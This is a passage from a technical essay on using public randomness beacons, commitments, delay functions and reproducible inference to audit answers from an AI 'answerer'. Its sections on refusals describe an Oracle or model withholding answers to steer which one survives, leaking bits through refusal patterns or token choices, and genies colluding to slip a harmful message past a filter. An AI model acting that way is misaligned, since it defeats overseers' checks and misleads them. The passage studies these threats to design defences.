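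The checker can also reveal *a* to the answerer alone and publish it only after the answer arrives. Accomplices then can't compute the rules during the search unless the answerer can tell them. But outsiders have to wait longer to check the draw, and the checker regains the last revealer's power to refuse. Timelock encryption could remove that power. If the checker encrypts *a* to a later drand round and puts the result in the record, everyone can read *a* when the round arrives. The round has to be late enough for the answerer to finish searching, and 11 colluding drand nodes could read *a* early.

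### When XOR is safe

A checker who doesn't fully trust any beacon can combine several with XOR. As with several outside contributors, one honest source is enough if every source fixes its value before it can learn the others. The honest source also has to be independent of the rest. If two sources are websites that relay the same drand round, for example, their values cancel out.

If the owner of one source can wait for the others to publish, that owner controls the result completely. If *a* and *b* are public and the owner of the third source wants the seed to be *z*, the owner publishes *a* XOR *b* XOR *z*, and the three values combine to *z*. Bentov and colleagues give the example of a draw that uses the last digits of closing share prices in New York and Hong Kong. A person who controls the display at the exchange that closes later can cheat without help in the other city, by waiting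 for the other exchange's prices and then adjusting the digits.

Bonneau recommends hashing the values together instead, which removes this direct control. But the last contributor can still try different values until the hash comes out the way it wants, which takes only seconds at m = 2^30. To prevent this, each contributor must be bound to its value before it sees the others.

The NIST format builds such an order into the pulses. Each pulse contains the hash of a random value that the beacon will release in the next one. To combine beacons A and B, which both emit a pulse every minute, a user proceeds as follows:

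1. Within 45 seconds of the named minute, the user collects a pulse from each beacon. Both beacons have now committed to their next values.
2. A minute later, the user collects the next pulses, which reveal those values, and checks them against the commitments.
3. The user hashes both first pulses, both revealed values and H together to get the seed.

If B is dishonest and A is honest, B must commit to its value before it sees A's. If B later changes its value, it will fail the check, which would be public evidence of cheating. B can still spoil the attempt by withholding its value. If both are dishonest, the procedure gives no protection, so Kelsey and colleagues advise using beacons run by independent organizations.

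drand doesn't publish commitments of this kind, but its key already determines its values. A checker could therefore combine it with the NIST beacon by naming a drand round that falls after NIST has committed to a value and before NIST reveals it. NIST can't adjust its value to drand's, and drand's nodes can't adjust theirs to anything. Steering the seed would require NIST to cooperate with 11 nodes, apart from NIST's option of withholding its value.

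### Slow functions

A delay function takes a set number of steps that a computer has to perform one after another. If the seed is the output of such a function applied to the pulse and H, the last contributor can't see the effect of its choice in time. For example, an Ethereum proposer has seconds to decide whether to skip its turn, so if the function takes an hour, the proposer has to decide without knowing the seed.

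With a verifiable delay function, the computer that does the slow calculation also produces a short proof, so everyone else can check the result quickly. The Chia blockchain has used one based on repeated squaring since 2021. Raikwar and Gligoroski describe Justin Drake's proposal to feed RANDAO's output into a verifiable delay function, but note that the proposal lacks a formal security analysis.

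The delay has to be longer than the attacker's head start. An hour's delay does not stop an operator who knew the pulse a day early and could run the function on many candidates in parallel. The owner of the fastest hardware also learns the seed before everyone else, which does no harm if the question is already final. But a very capable answerer might find a way to compute the function fast enough for the last contributor to preview the result.

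Delay functions also let anyone take part. Bonneau describes a protocol called Cornucopia, in which a coordinator collects random values from any number of people, publishes one short value that commits the coordinator to all of them, and gives each person proof that their value was included. A delay function then turns the short value into the output. Anyone who contributed a truly random value and checks the proof can trust the result, even if everyone else colluded. A developer's critics could each contribute to the seed without having to trust the developer or one another.

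Cleve's theorem rules out fair coin flipping when half of the participants cheat. Bonneau and three co-authors proved in 2025 that any protocol that overcomes this limit needs some kind of delay function.

### Certified quantum randomness

Statistical tests can't expose a beacon whose operator plays back random bits recorded last year. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (Amer, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2025) compares such a beacon to a memory stick swapped in for a random number generator. Certified randomness protocols, such as the one using quantum circuits that Yeoh and colleagues proposed for seeds, make the operator answer fresh challenges that only a quantum computer can answer quickly. Users can check the answers over the internet without trusting the machine.

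A user colluding with the operator could choose challenges whose answers the operator had prepared. Amer and colleagues have the users draw the challenge together by coin flipping, so one honest user is enough to keep it unpredictable. This seems circular for a checker who needs only one short seed, because the users could use their joint coin flips as the seed. But the quantum computer can turn a short shared string into a longer one, which matters more for a beacon that has to serve many draws.

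A trapped-ion quantum computer has already run one of these protocols, but checking the result took supercomputers, and the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the circuits. Jain, Mutreja and Roberts designed a protocol that is quick to check and doesn't need a trusted seed (*Certified Randomness with Optimal Rate*, 2026). For each pulse, the operator's quantum computer produces a proof tied to a label, which contains the beacon's name, the time period, all earlier pulses and, if users wish, a registered record such as H. Anyone can then compute the pulse from the proof with an ordinary program. The protocol's security proof treats a public hash function as perfectly random.

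The operator can still run the machine, compute the pulse, and start again if it dislikes the result. With t runs it can fix about log₂ t bits, as many as it could by grinding seeds. Jain and colleagues show that no protocol can prevent this if the users' program makes no random choices of its own, and that their protocol allows essentially no more than this. A short deadline after registration would limit the number of runs.

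The protocol has not been implemented. It is based on one by Yamakawa and Zhandry that, according to Amer and colleagues, the quantum computers of 2025 could not run. It also can't make the operator publish. Jain and colleagues say a working beacon would need a separate mechanism for that, such as an honest substitute or a rule for choosing the first valid pulse that arrives on time.

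## Failed draws, refusals and retries

A draw can fail even when the beacon delivers its pulse on time, because there may be no acceptable answer that meets the resulting constraint. The checker then needs another seed, and each new seed gives someone another chance to get the result they want.

### How often a draw leaves one answer

Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 how to reduce a problem's solutions to one with random odd-or-even rules. Their success rate depends on the average number of survivors, a = |S|/m. Any given answer survives with probability 1/m, and it survives together with some other answer with probability less than |S|/m². Subtracting the second number from the first and adding up over all of S gives

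P(exactly one survivor) ≥ a(1 − a).

If the checker knows that S has exactly 2^k members, it uses k + 1 rules, so a is 1/2 and the draw leaves a single answer with probability at least 1/4. If it knows only that |S| is between 2^k and 2^(k+1), it uses k + 2 rules. Then a is at least 1/4 and 1 − a is at least 1/2, so the probability is at least 1/8. Dell, Kabanets and colleagues (2011) proved in *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* that a constraint chosen without looking at the question can't leave a single answer with probability much higher than 1/e (about 37%), even if the checker roughly knows the size of S.

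In the running example, S has 2^40 members. If m is 2^41 and the hash values are independent, about 61% of draws leave no answer, 30% leave one and 9% leave several. The checker can't tell when several answers remain, because an answerer that finds two can submit only one of them.

A draw is much less likely to succeed if the checker has no idea how large S is. With n-bit answers, the right number of rules could be anything up to about n, so a random guess is right about one time in n. Fried and Yaron (2025), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem*, use a guarantee of 1/(8n) per draw. For a 1,000-bit answer that is one in 8,000, and a checker relying on it would need about 55,000 draws to be 99.9% sure of at least one success. If the checker knows that |S| is between 2^30 and 2^50, it has only twenty doublings to choose from, and each draw succeeds with probability at least 1/160.

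Dell and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can leave exactly one answer with probability better than order 1/n. A constraint that keeps one string in m works well only when |S| is close to m. If S is much smaller, usually nothing survives, and if it is much larger, many answers do. Suppose the approximate size of S is picked at random from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(n−1). For any m, the chances of a single survivor at these n sizes add up to at most about 1.44, so the average chance is at most about 1.44/n.

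### Whether reading the question helps

A procedure that reads the question first might choose a better constraint. Dell and colleagues showed that an efficient procedure of this kind is unlikely to succeed more than two-thirds of the time.

The argument uses two puzzles, A and B. A has exactly one solution, which is known, and B has at most one. The task is to solve either puzzle. If B has no solution, A's solution is the only answer, so it must survive in more than two-thirds of runs. If B has a solution, the two solutions can't both survive that often, because they would then survive together in more than a third of runs, and the procedure leaves two answers in less than a third. At least one of them therefore survives in two-thirds of runs or fewer, which shows that the other puzzle has a solution. For puzzles that take ℓ bits to write down, a well-chosen list of at most ℓ + 1 solved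 puzzles is enough to recognise all the solvable ones.

The same would follow for every problem whose answers are quick to test. With a reference sheet of modest length for each problem size, a computer could quickly tell which problems of that size have answers. Karp and Lipton proved that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, as Hirsch (2026) recalls in *The Ultimate Karp-Lipton Collapse*. The lowest level of this hierarchy contains the problems that computers can solve quickly, and each higher level contains those they could solve quickly with a solver for the level below. If the hierarchy collapses, the levels above a certain point add no new problems.

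Few researchers expect a collapse, but nobody has ruled it out. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026) describes the assumption that no collapse occurs as a generalisation of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are quick to test but hard to find. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of that conjecture. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers have considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

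Recent results leave even less room for improvement. In *Constant-Probability Witness Isolation Implies NP ⊆ P/poly*, Ben Daniel (2026) derived the same collapse from any fixed success rate above zero. A month later, Daniel's *Near-Inverse-Linear Barriers for Explicit Affine Witness Isolation* (2026) showed that for constraints written as odd-or-even rules, even a success rate that shrinks like 1/n^0.99 would cause the collapse, so a checker gains almost nothing by reading the question. For other kinds of constraint, the range between 1/n and 1/log n is still open.

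These limits apply only to a checker without a reliable solver. *Derandomizing Isolation In Catalytic Logspace* (2025) shows that a procedure can always narrow the answers down to exactly one if it can ask such a solver whether various problems have solutions. *Witness Finding in the Black-Box Setting*, by Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe, shows that n yes-or-no questions are enough to find an n-bit answer if each question can depend on earlier replies, but a checker that has to ask them all at once needs on the order of n². The answerer could act as the solver, but the checker can verify only a yes, by testing the answer that comes with it, and has to take every "no answer found" on trust.

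### What a refusal is worth

Suppose m equals |S|, so that one answer survives on average, and the hash values are independent. An honest answerer finds a survivor in 63% of draws, so it needs 1.6 draws on average. A dishonest one could report "no answer found" unless a survivor is in the eighth of S it most prefers. About 12% of draws leave such a survivor, so it would need 8.5 draws on average, and the roughly seven extra draws would gain it three bits of choice. In general, waiting for a survivor from a favoured fraction f of S gains log₂(1/f) bits and takes about 1/f draws, so ten bits take about a thousand draws and twenty take about a million.

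A checker who knew |S| would soon become suspicious, since an honest answerer fails seven times in a row only about once in 1,100 series. But an answerer that accepts only its favourite eighth of S fails exactly as often as an honest one would if S were an eighth of the size. A checker whose estimate of |S| could be eight times too high therefore can't tell the two apart by counting failures, and has no grounds for an accusation. The answerer could prove that S is large by listing survivors, but one that is withholding answers has no reason to do so.

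Refusals can also carry a message, like the aborted signatures in the fail-stop channel. If the checker allows ten draws and stops at the first answer, the answerer can respond in any of the ten rounds or not at all. These eleven possible outcomes can convey about 3.5 bits. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* pointed out that choosing whether to answer gives an Oracle one bit per question, and wondered whether it could conquer the world with a kilobyte sent this way. Fischer replied that the leak could be much worse than a kilobyte if people let the Oracle trick them into asking many questions or weakening the constraint.

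### Lowering m

When no answer satisfies the constraint, it is natural to loosen it. One commenter proposed starting with a huge m and slowly reducing it until, after many failures, the answerer finds a proof. The answerer would then have only a couple of bits of choice. If the answerer is honest, this works well and removes the need to estimate |S|.

Fischer called lowering m after a refusal dangerous, because an Oracle could withhold its answers until m was low enough for a harmful one to survive. If the checker in the running example starts at m = 2^30 and halves m after each refusal, twenty refusals bring m down to 2^10, the size of D, and one favoured answer then survives on average. If m stayed at 2^30, the chance of a favoured answer surviving the original draw or any of twenty more would be at most about one in 50,000.

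The commenter replied that the checker should give up on an Oracle that deceptively withholds answers. This advice is sound if the checker can detect the deception, but a refusal looks the same as an honest failure. Fischer saw one use for lowering m repeatedly. The checker could ask for outputs it believes to be dangerous, discard them, and learn something about how many there are.

Christiano's genie scheme has the same weakness in its binary search for the number of rules. Suppose the right number is about 40, but the genies stay silent whenever a question involves more than ten rules. The search then stops at ten, and the last genie can choose among about 2^30 proofs. If the search runs from 0 to 40 rules, only four genies would have to stay silent when they could have answered.

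### A checker who calls a result a failure

A checker who dislikes an answer can also discard it and report that the answerer found nothing. In the licensing example, an honest draw leaves no recommendation 37% of the time, so an honest developer needs about 1.6 draws on average. If the developer instead wants a recommendation from the half it prefers, and reports a failure whenever the draw leaves none from that half, it needs about 2.5. Steering the result by one bit therefore takes about one extra failed draw, which would not seem unusual.

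However, outsiders can sometimes refute a reported claim that no answer both passes the test and meets the constraint for that seed, by finding one. In the licensing example, a critic with the list of passing recommendations can search it with only a thousand hash evaluations. Finding such an answer doesn't show who was at fault, because the answerer may have withheld it from an honest checker or simply missed it. This method also doesn't help with a hard theorem, where nobody else can find even one proof.

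### Punishing the answerer for refusing

To deter refusal, Christiano proposed in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the owner destroy any genie that fails to get a valid proof past the filter and release any genie that succeeds. A genie can't fake a success, so it can lie only by withholding a proof it could have given. The owner also punishes honest failures, but Christiano pointed out that a genie without a valid proof can't affect the filter's report, so the threat can't lead it to do anything harmful.

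Jimrandomh answered Yudkowsky's objection about coordination by arguing that the genies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other. Each genie cares first about escaping punishment and only then about destroying the world, so it prefers that they all answer honestly. The argument depends on the owner committing to complete the procedure, whatever the genies are likely to do.

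Another commenter, nshepperd, described how the genies might still gain by coordinating. If one genie wants paperclips, another staples and a third buckets, each could agree to supply only proofs that contain a harmful message leading people to build a free AI that serves a compromise among their goals. Each genie would get less than it would from ruling the world alone, but possibly enough to outweigh the punishment. Christiano agreed that this would defeat the scheme, and replied that the genies need goals that make them prefer the owner's reward now to world domination later. One example was a genie that wants to produce the first paperclip as soon as possible, and another was an AI that cares only that someone presses its reward button before its punishment button.

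Vladimir Nesov argued that the owner should think of the genies as making a single decision together, because it is misleading to picture each one trying to save itself. A later commenter suggested that each genie might commit to cooperating before looking for a proof, when it didn't yet know whether it would be sacrificed. Christiano, who had by then learned more about decision theories in which agents reason this way, replied that the scheme doesn't work. In an earlier edit, he had given an example of how a simple incentive can fail. An AI that wants its button pressed might not press it, because it suspects that it is in a simulation and that the real button will be pressed only if the simulated one isn't.

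Jimrandomh's reply holds if the genies have the goals Christiano assumed. Jimrandomh doubted they would, since a genie that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment. The same doubt applies to any checker that relies on punishment. The checker uses random constraints because it doesn't know what the answerer wants, so it can't assume the answerer fears a particular penalty.

### Rules for declared retries

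A checker can limit the damage by treating a series of draws as one draw with a fixed number of chances, T. The bound T|D|/m then holds no matter who reports the failures or why.

A short series can even be better than a single draw. Suppose the checker in the running example replaces the single draw at m = 2^30 with ten draws at m = 2^40. Each leaves at least one survivor with probability at least 1/2, so all ten fail with probability at most 2^−10, about the same bound as before. But the bound on the probability that a favoured answer ever survives falls from one in a million to 10 × 2^−30, or about one in a hundred million. The answerer has more work to do, because it may have to go through about a trillion valid answers per draw instead of a billion.

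The checker has to register the schedule before the first draw, including the number of draws, the value of m, the pulse for each draw and the deadline for each search. Otherwise it can decide after seeing a result whether another draw is allowed. Even with a registered schedule, a checker that runs out of draws can change a few words and register the question as new. Outsiders can see this if the register is public, but someone has to judge whether the two questions are really the same.

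The seeds should be numbered and come from one source, so that nobody can choose which seed counts as the next. Each seed should also use its own later pulse. If the checker derives all ten seeds from one pulse, the answerer sees them together and can refuse until it reaches the draw with the best survivor. With one survivor per draw, that survivor would be about 9% from the top of the answerer's ranking on average. If the answerer doesn't know the later seeds, it risks a worse draw each time it refuses, but with the best strategy its answer would still average about 14% from the top. An honest answer would average the middle of the ranking, so separate pulses reduce the advantage of refusing only slightly.

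The checker must accept the first answer that passes the test and meets the constraint, even if the answer is disappointing. Anyone can enforce this rule when answers arrive in public. If answers go only to the checker, the checker can suppress an answer and report a failure. The rule also does not prevent runs that the checker never declares.

A cap on the number of draws makes refusing risky for an answerer that wants people to use its answer. If it holds out for its favourite eighth and m equals |S|, it has a 71% chance of getting it within ten draws and a 29% chance of delivering nothing. Refusing isn't risky for an answerer that would be happy to leave the question unanswered. The cap also works only if the checker can accept having no answer, and a checker with an urgent question will be tempted to make an exception.

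The checker shouldn't lower m during the series. Even if it announces the falling values in advance, a patient answerer can wait for the lowest, so that value largely determines the protection. With m fixed, an overestimate of |S| can leave an honest answerer with no answer that meets the constraints. If S had 2^37 members instead of the estimated 2^40, ten draws at m = 2^40 would all fail about 29% of the time. The checker would then have to drop the question or get better evidence about |S| from a source other than the answerer's refusals.

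Giving the same question and seed to several answerers makes it harder to withhold an answer, because one honest answer ends the series. Fischer relies on such comparisons to catch a deceptive Oracle, which the checker could then retrain or scrap. To avoid being caught, the Oracles would have to predict correctly, for every kind of question, whether people and the other Oracles could find the answer. But Fischer concedes that all Oracles above some level of ability might find the same strategy, such as refusing one recognisable class of problems until people drop the constraint. Copies of one model are especially likely to do this. Systems from different developers are better, although the weaker ones may honestly fail on questions the strongest could answer. Each system may also have its own set of favoured answers, so the bound has to add together the sizes of these sets. The record also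 needs a rule for choosing between different survivors submitted by two systems, or the checker will get to choose.

Finally, the checker should publish every failed draw with its number and seed. Readers can then count the draws, use the right T in the bound, and compare the number of failures with the number expected from the estimate of |S|. They can also keep looking for survivors under the old seeds. A stronger system may later find one and expose a refusal that nobody can refute today, but by then people may have been relying for years on the answer from a later draw.

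## A complete run, and what an outsider can verify

The failed draws, once published, are one part of a record that lets outsiders check a whole run. *Accountable Algorithms*, by Kroll and colleagues, sets conditions for computer systems that make random choices about people. The choices must be outside the operator's control, unpredictable to everyone, and binding on the operator, so that it can't run the system several times and pick the result it prefers.

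### The visa lottery

Their test case is the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year. The State Department sorts applicants into six regional groups by country of birth, ranks each group in random order and takes winners from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people. That suspicion can endanger the winners, because others may take a visa as proof that its holder secretly works for the United States. Programming errors also led the department to announce wrong results in the 2012 lottery.

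Reading the source code can't settle such doubts. The program takes its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat a past draw. Publishing the applicants' data would help, but it would also invade their privacy. Kroll and colleagues propose a different procedure:

1. Long before the draw, the department publishes a commitment to its source code in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
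2. It also commits to the data in every application.
3. The seed comes from a public ceremony, or from outside organisations together with a value that the department published earlier. Mixing in a hash of each application stops the department from choosing winners by rearranging the applications.
4. The department publishes the results with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces readers that the committed program, run on the committed data, gives those results, but it reveals neither the program nor the data.

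A court can later order the department to open the commitments. But the department could still add invented applicants and give their places to anyone it liked. Kroll and colleagues say this is technically difficult to rule out, and refer to research on secure voting.

A constrained answer is easier to audit than this lottery in one respect, because the auditor can test the result of the answerer's search without repeating the search.

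### NoCherry: a draw with independent witnesses

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a working system of this kind called NoCherry. They built it for organisations that keep an AI benchmark private so that models can't learn its questions in training. Outsiders still want to know whether the questions are any good, so the organisation shows them a sample. If it picks the sample itself, it can leave out the flawed questions. With NoCherry, the sample comes from a public draw:

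1. The organisation hashes each item together with a random salt, which keeps outsiders from guessing the item.
2. It signs the list of hashes together with the sampling rate, a name for the audit and the number *a* of the current round of drand's quicknet beacon.
3. It sends the list to several servers run by independent operators.
4. The pulse from round *a* + 2 and the hash of the signed list determine the sample.
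5. Each server returns a signed receipt with the time of registration and the selected items.
6. The organisation reveals those items and their salts, and anyone can check them against the receipts without contacting a server.

Quicknet's three-second schedule gives the organisation between two and five seconds to reach every server. A server rejects a list that arrives less than a second before the pulse.

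Putting *a* in the signed list makes every server use the same round. In trials where three servers each used the next round after the list arrived, they used different rounds half the time when the first and last arrivals were 1.5 seconds apart. With the round fixed in advance, the servers accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and all 807 used the prescribed round. The experimenters had deliberately delayed most of the submissions, which explains many of the rejections. The servers ran on a local testbed, so the trials didn't measure delays across the internet.

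Each server accepts only one list under any name. Without this rule, an organisation could register five versions of the list, with different salts or in a different order, and show outsiders only the version whose sample contained the fewest bad items. Suppose that ten of 1,000 items are bad and the sample covers 10%. One honest draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten bad items. With five versions, the chance that at least one draw misses them all is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. With fifty bad items, the chance rises only from 0.45% to 2.2%.

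Fines can't easily deter someone who can make hidden attempts. If one item is bad, a 10% sample catches it one time in ten, so a fine of nine times the gain is enough to deter someone who weighs only the expected result. With five hidden attempts, Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the fine would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

The organisation can also abandon a draw. It sees the sample as soon as the pulse appears, so it could hide a bad result, claim that a server had failed, and start again under a new name. The auditor therefore chooses the name and the required servers beforehand, and asks those servers afterwards what they registered. If any of them holds a list under that name, the organisation must complete that audit or fail it. A new name is acceptable only if every server answers and none has a list under the old one. One honest server among those required is enough to enforce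 the rule, but a real fault at one server can make an honest organisation fail the audit.

For a constrained answer, the checker registers the record of the question instead of the list. Five hidden runs then raise the chance of getting an answer the checker would be happy with from one in a million to only five in a million, but from 35% to 88%. The name rule therefore matters most when a large share of the answers would satisfy the checker.

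### One run from start to finish

The eight queens puzzle is an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose an institute asks a model to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The answer is a string of eight digits giving the queen's row in each column. The puzzle has 92 solutions, so |S| = 92. Suppose also that someone wants the solution to have a queen in the corner at column 1, row 1. Four solutions do, so |D| = 4.

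The institute sets m = 16. The chance that a favoured solution survives is then at most 4/16, or 25%, and the chance that nothing survives is at most 15/92, or about 16%. A real run would need a question with far more answers to get useful bounds.

Computing a modern hash by hand is impractical, so the example below uses invented values for H and the pulse. As a stand-in for the seed, it uses the first 25 hexadecimal digits of e after the point.

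| Time (UTC) | Event | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The institute finishes the record and names it "Queens 1" | Question, test program, m = 16, method for making the rules, drand round due at 12:00, one draw, answer due by 13:00 |
| 09:05 | It hashes the record | H = 7c1d94e0… |
| 09:06 | Three independent servers register H and sign receipts | 09:06:01, 09:06:01 and 09:06:02 |
| 12:00 | drand emits the named pulse | 4f8203ba… |
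| 12:01 | The institute hashes H and the pulse together | Seed = b7e151 628aed 2a6abf 715880 9 |
| 12:02 | It gives the model the question and the rules | Four odd-or-even rules |
| 12:03 | The model answers | 62714853 |
| 12:04 | The institute tests the answer | No queen attacks another, and the answer meets all four rules |
| 12:10 | It publishes everything | Record, receipts, pulse, seed, rules and answer |

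To apply the rules, the institute subtracts one from each digit of the answer and writes the result as three bits. This turns 62714853 into

101 001 110 000 011 111 100 010.

Each block of six digits in the seed also gives 24 bits, and a 1 marks a position that counts. The seed's last digit, 9, is 1001 in binary, so rules 1 and 4 require an odd number of ones, and rules 2 and 3 require an even number.

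| Rule | Positions that count | Ones in the answer at those positions | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 101 111 110 000 101 010 001 | 7 | Odd |
| 2 | 011 000 101 000 101 011 101 101 | 6 | Even |
| 3 | 001 010 100 110 101 010 111 111 | 6 | Even |
| 4 | 011 100 010 101 100 010 000 000 | 3 | Odd |

None of the other 91 solutions meets all four rules, so only one valid answer was left. That was luck, since a draw at m = 16 leaves 5.75 solutions on average.

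With the same numbers, a single draw has a 22% to 25% chance of leaving at least one corner solution, but ten secret draws raise that chance above 90%. This is why the institute needs the receipts.

### What the auditor recomputes

An auditor with the published record can repeat every step except the model's search.

| What the auditor checks | Fraud that the check exposes |
|---|---|
| The hash of the published record equals H | A question, test or m that the checker changed later |
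| Every required server registered H before the pulse | A record that the checker wrote after seeing the pulse |
| The servers hold no other record under the agreed name | A second draw, or a draw that the checker abandoned |
| drand's signature matches the pulse and the named round | An invented pulse, or a round picked for its result |
| H and the pulse give the seed, and the seed gives the rules | Rules written to fit an answer |
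| The answer passes the test program | A wrong answer |
| The answer meets every rule | An answer picked without regard to the draw |
| The answer uses only material from before the pulse | A software package or file made to fit the rules |
| The published draws match the registered schedule | A retry that the record didn't allow |

The auditor has to contact the servers only to ask about other records, so the other checks still work years later, even if the servers have shut down. However, the receipts are only as reliable as the servers' clocks and the honesty of their operators. An operator who works with the checker can put an earlier time on a receipt, and the auditor can't detect this from that receipt alone. To backdate the whole record, the checker would need help from the operator of every required server.

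### What the record leaves open

All nine checks can succeed even though someone rigged the run.

The checker may have chosen the question to suit an answer. If the institute had asked for a solution with a queen in the corner, S would have shrunk to the four favoured solutions, and any survivor of the draw would have been one of them. The record shows when the institute settled the question, but not why. NoCherry has the same limit, since a random sample provides no information about items that the organisation left off its list. Readers have to judge the question for themselves, which is easier if the checker's critics helped to write it.

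The checker may also have made runs under another name. Anyone can create new signing keys for free, so a developer could register the same question through several front organisations and publicise only one. Karamuk and colleagues leave this problem to whoever uses NoCherry. They plan a deployment in which a group of institutions will share a benchmark and each will have one invited account.

The answerer may have withheld an answer. If the model in the example had reported failure, the record would show a failed draw. Readers could find the missing solution themselves, but only because the puzzle is easy.

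Finally, someone may have known the pulse early. Yeoh and colleagues point out that no ordinary beacon can prove its value is fresh if everyone who runs it is corrupt. If the checker in the example had known the noon pulse at nine o'clock, the published record would look the same.

### Keeping secrets and opening them later

Some of what an auditor needs may be confidential. A company may not want rivals to see its question, and an answer may be too dangerous to publish.

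*CSAR*, by Backes, Druschel and colleagues, deals with a similar conflict in networks of computers whose owners don't trust one another. Each machine keeps a log, and an auditor replays the log to check whether the machine followed its program. If the program makes random choices, the auditor needs the seed, but the seed also reveals the machine's secrets and all its later choices. The machine could choose a new seed after each audit, but it could then pick one that gave it favorable results.

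In CSAR, a joint coin toss fixes a starting value. The machine then uses a secret RSA key to compute each new value from the one before, and hashes the values to get its random numbers. Anyone can use the public key to work backwards from the latest value to verify all the earlier ones, but only the machine can compute the next one. Producing a random number took less than 20 microseconds with a 1024-bit key, though a checker would now need a longer key.

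A checker with many questions could use such a chain to prove past seeds without revealing future ones to the answerer. But Backes and colleagues accept that a machine can predict its own values, so the checker could still choose questions to suit the seeds. The checker should therefore get the seed from a beacon and keep only the question and the answer secret.

Publishing only hashes of the texts hides them, unless they are short or predictable enough to guess. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a tax office that publishes a hash of each taxpayer's name and social security number before a random draw for audits. There are only a billion possible numbers, so anyone could try them all for a given name. Salts prevent this, but they let the office enter one taxpayer many times without anyone noticing, because every copy gets a different hash.

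A checker that draws one answer from a hidden batch could cheat in the same way by filling the batch with copies of its favourite. A verifiable random function, which gives each text a single output, would make the copies visible, but it wouldn't reveal that the checker had left an answer out.

Delayed opening is a workable compromise. The checker registers a salted hash of the full record and announces when it will open the record and the answer. It then runs the draw and publishes a commitment to the answer as soon as the answer arrives. Until the opening date, outsiders know only that the record existed before the pulse, but an auditor bound to secrecy can check the rest at once. If the checker misses the date, outsiders should treat the run as failed, just as a NoCherry audit fails if the organisation doesn't reveal a selected item.

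Delay doesn't help with an answer that must stay secret permanently. A zero-knowledge proof, as in the redesigned visa lottery, could show that the hidden answer passes the test and meets the rules. Outsiders could then verify the draw without seeing the answer, but they would have to take its content on trust.

### Re-running the model

The checks also don't show that the model wrote the answer. In the queens example, the institute could have solved the puzzle with an ordinary program. In a run with several survivors, a checker could discard the model's answer and publish another survivor it found on its own. An auditor can rule this out by running the model again.

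A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token, then uses the scores and a random number generator to pick one. The generator starts from a number called the sampling seed, which is separate from the seed for the constraint. A second run with the same model, prompt, software and sampling seed should in principle produce the same text.

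In practice, running the same model on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce the same text. Computers round when they add fractions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends partly on how many other requests the computer is processing at the same time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on one prompt gave 80 different texts, even though the model always took the token with the highest score. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that texts agreed in only 52.59% of comparisons under ordinary batching, and in all of them when the batch had a fixed shape.

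Engineers have largely solved this problem for models they run themselves. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published methods that keep the order of the additions the same whatever else the computer is processing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with these methods, 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B gave identical output, but more slowly than usual. *Detent* (2026) describes a way to do this on several GPUs at close to normal speed, and *LLM-42* (2026) limits the extra work to requests that need it, such as audits. According to *Vosti* (2026), the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang now have similar modes.

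*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) settles disputes by repeating the run exactly. The signed request fixes the software, the type of GPU, the driver, the sampling method and the sampling seed. The operator runs the model, posts an encrypted copy of the request and the output, and signs a receipt with hashes of both. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee then decrypts the copy inside protected hardware, runs the model again and compares the outputs byte for byte. The text can stay secret even during a challenge, as long as the hardware is secure and at least two-thirds of the committee, weighted by the money they have at stake, are honest.

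If the auditor can't match the original hardware exactly, Karvonen and colleagues offer a test that tolerates small differences. In the sampling method they study, the sampling seed fixes a random number g for each possible token. The model adds this number to the token's score ℓ, scaled by a temperature setting T, and picks the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T·g.

The auditor feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and computes these totals at every position. The auditor then records the gap between the highest total and the published token's total, which is zero if the published token has the highest. Rounding causes a few small gaps, whereas a different model or sampling seed causes many large ones.

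In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The test could detect four-bit compression of the model's weights within 300 tokens, and a wrong sampling seed after 100 to 500. Smaller changes, such as a slightly higher temperature, took thousands of tokens to detect, and sometimes went undetected when the auditor accepted results from several types of GPU.

The tolerance leaves some room for cheating. In a text of 1,000 tokens, up to about 20 may differ for innocent reasons, and each usually has two or three plausible alternatives. Someone who chose deliberately among these could hide roughly twenty bits in the text, which would not be possible if the text had to be repeated exactly.

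The checker can grind the sampling seed as well as the constraint seed. The registered record should therefore include a rule for deriving the sampling seed from the pulse, for example by hashing H, the pulse and the word "sampling". If the run is exactly repeatable, the checker then gets the same text every time it reruns the model in secret.

An auditor can also repeat the run to find out who was responsible for a failed draw. If the model reports failure again with the same sampling seed, the checker didn't suppress an answer. The auditor still can't tell whether the model couldn't find an answer or withheld one.

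This works best for a model that reads a prompt and writes a reply. An agent that searches the web or runs programs for hours gets outside results that may differ on a second run, so the record has to include them. Alves and colleagues allow the request to contain a commitment to such material.

The most serious limit is that the test by Karvonen and colleagues needs the model's weights and sampling code, so outsiders can use it on open-weight models but not on closed ones. Commercial services don't offer a way around this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a check on July 30, 2026, in which services accepted a sampling seed but returned different text when the researchers repeated the same request.

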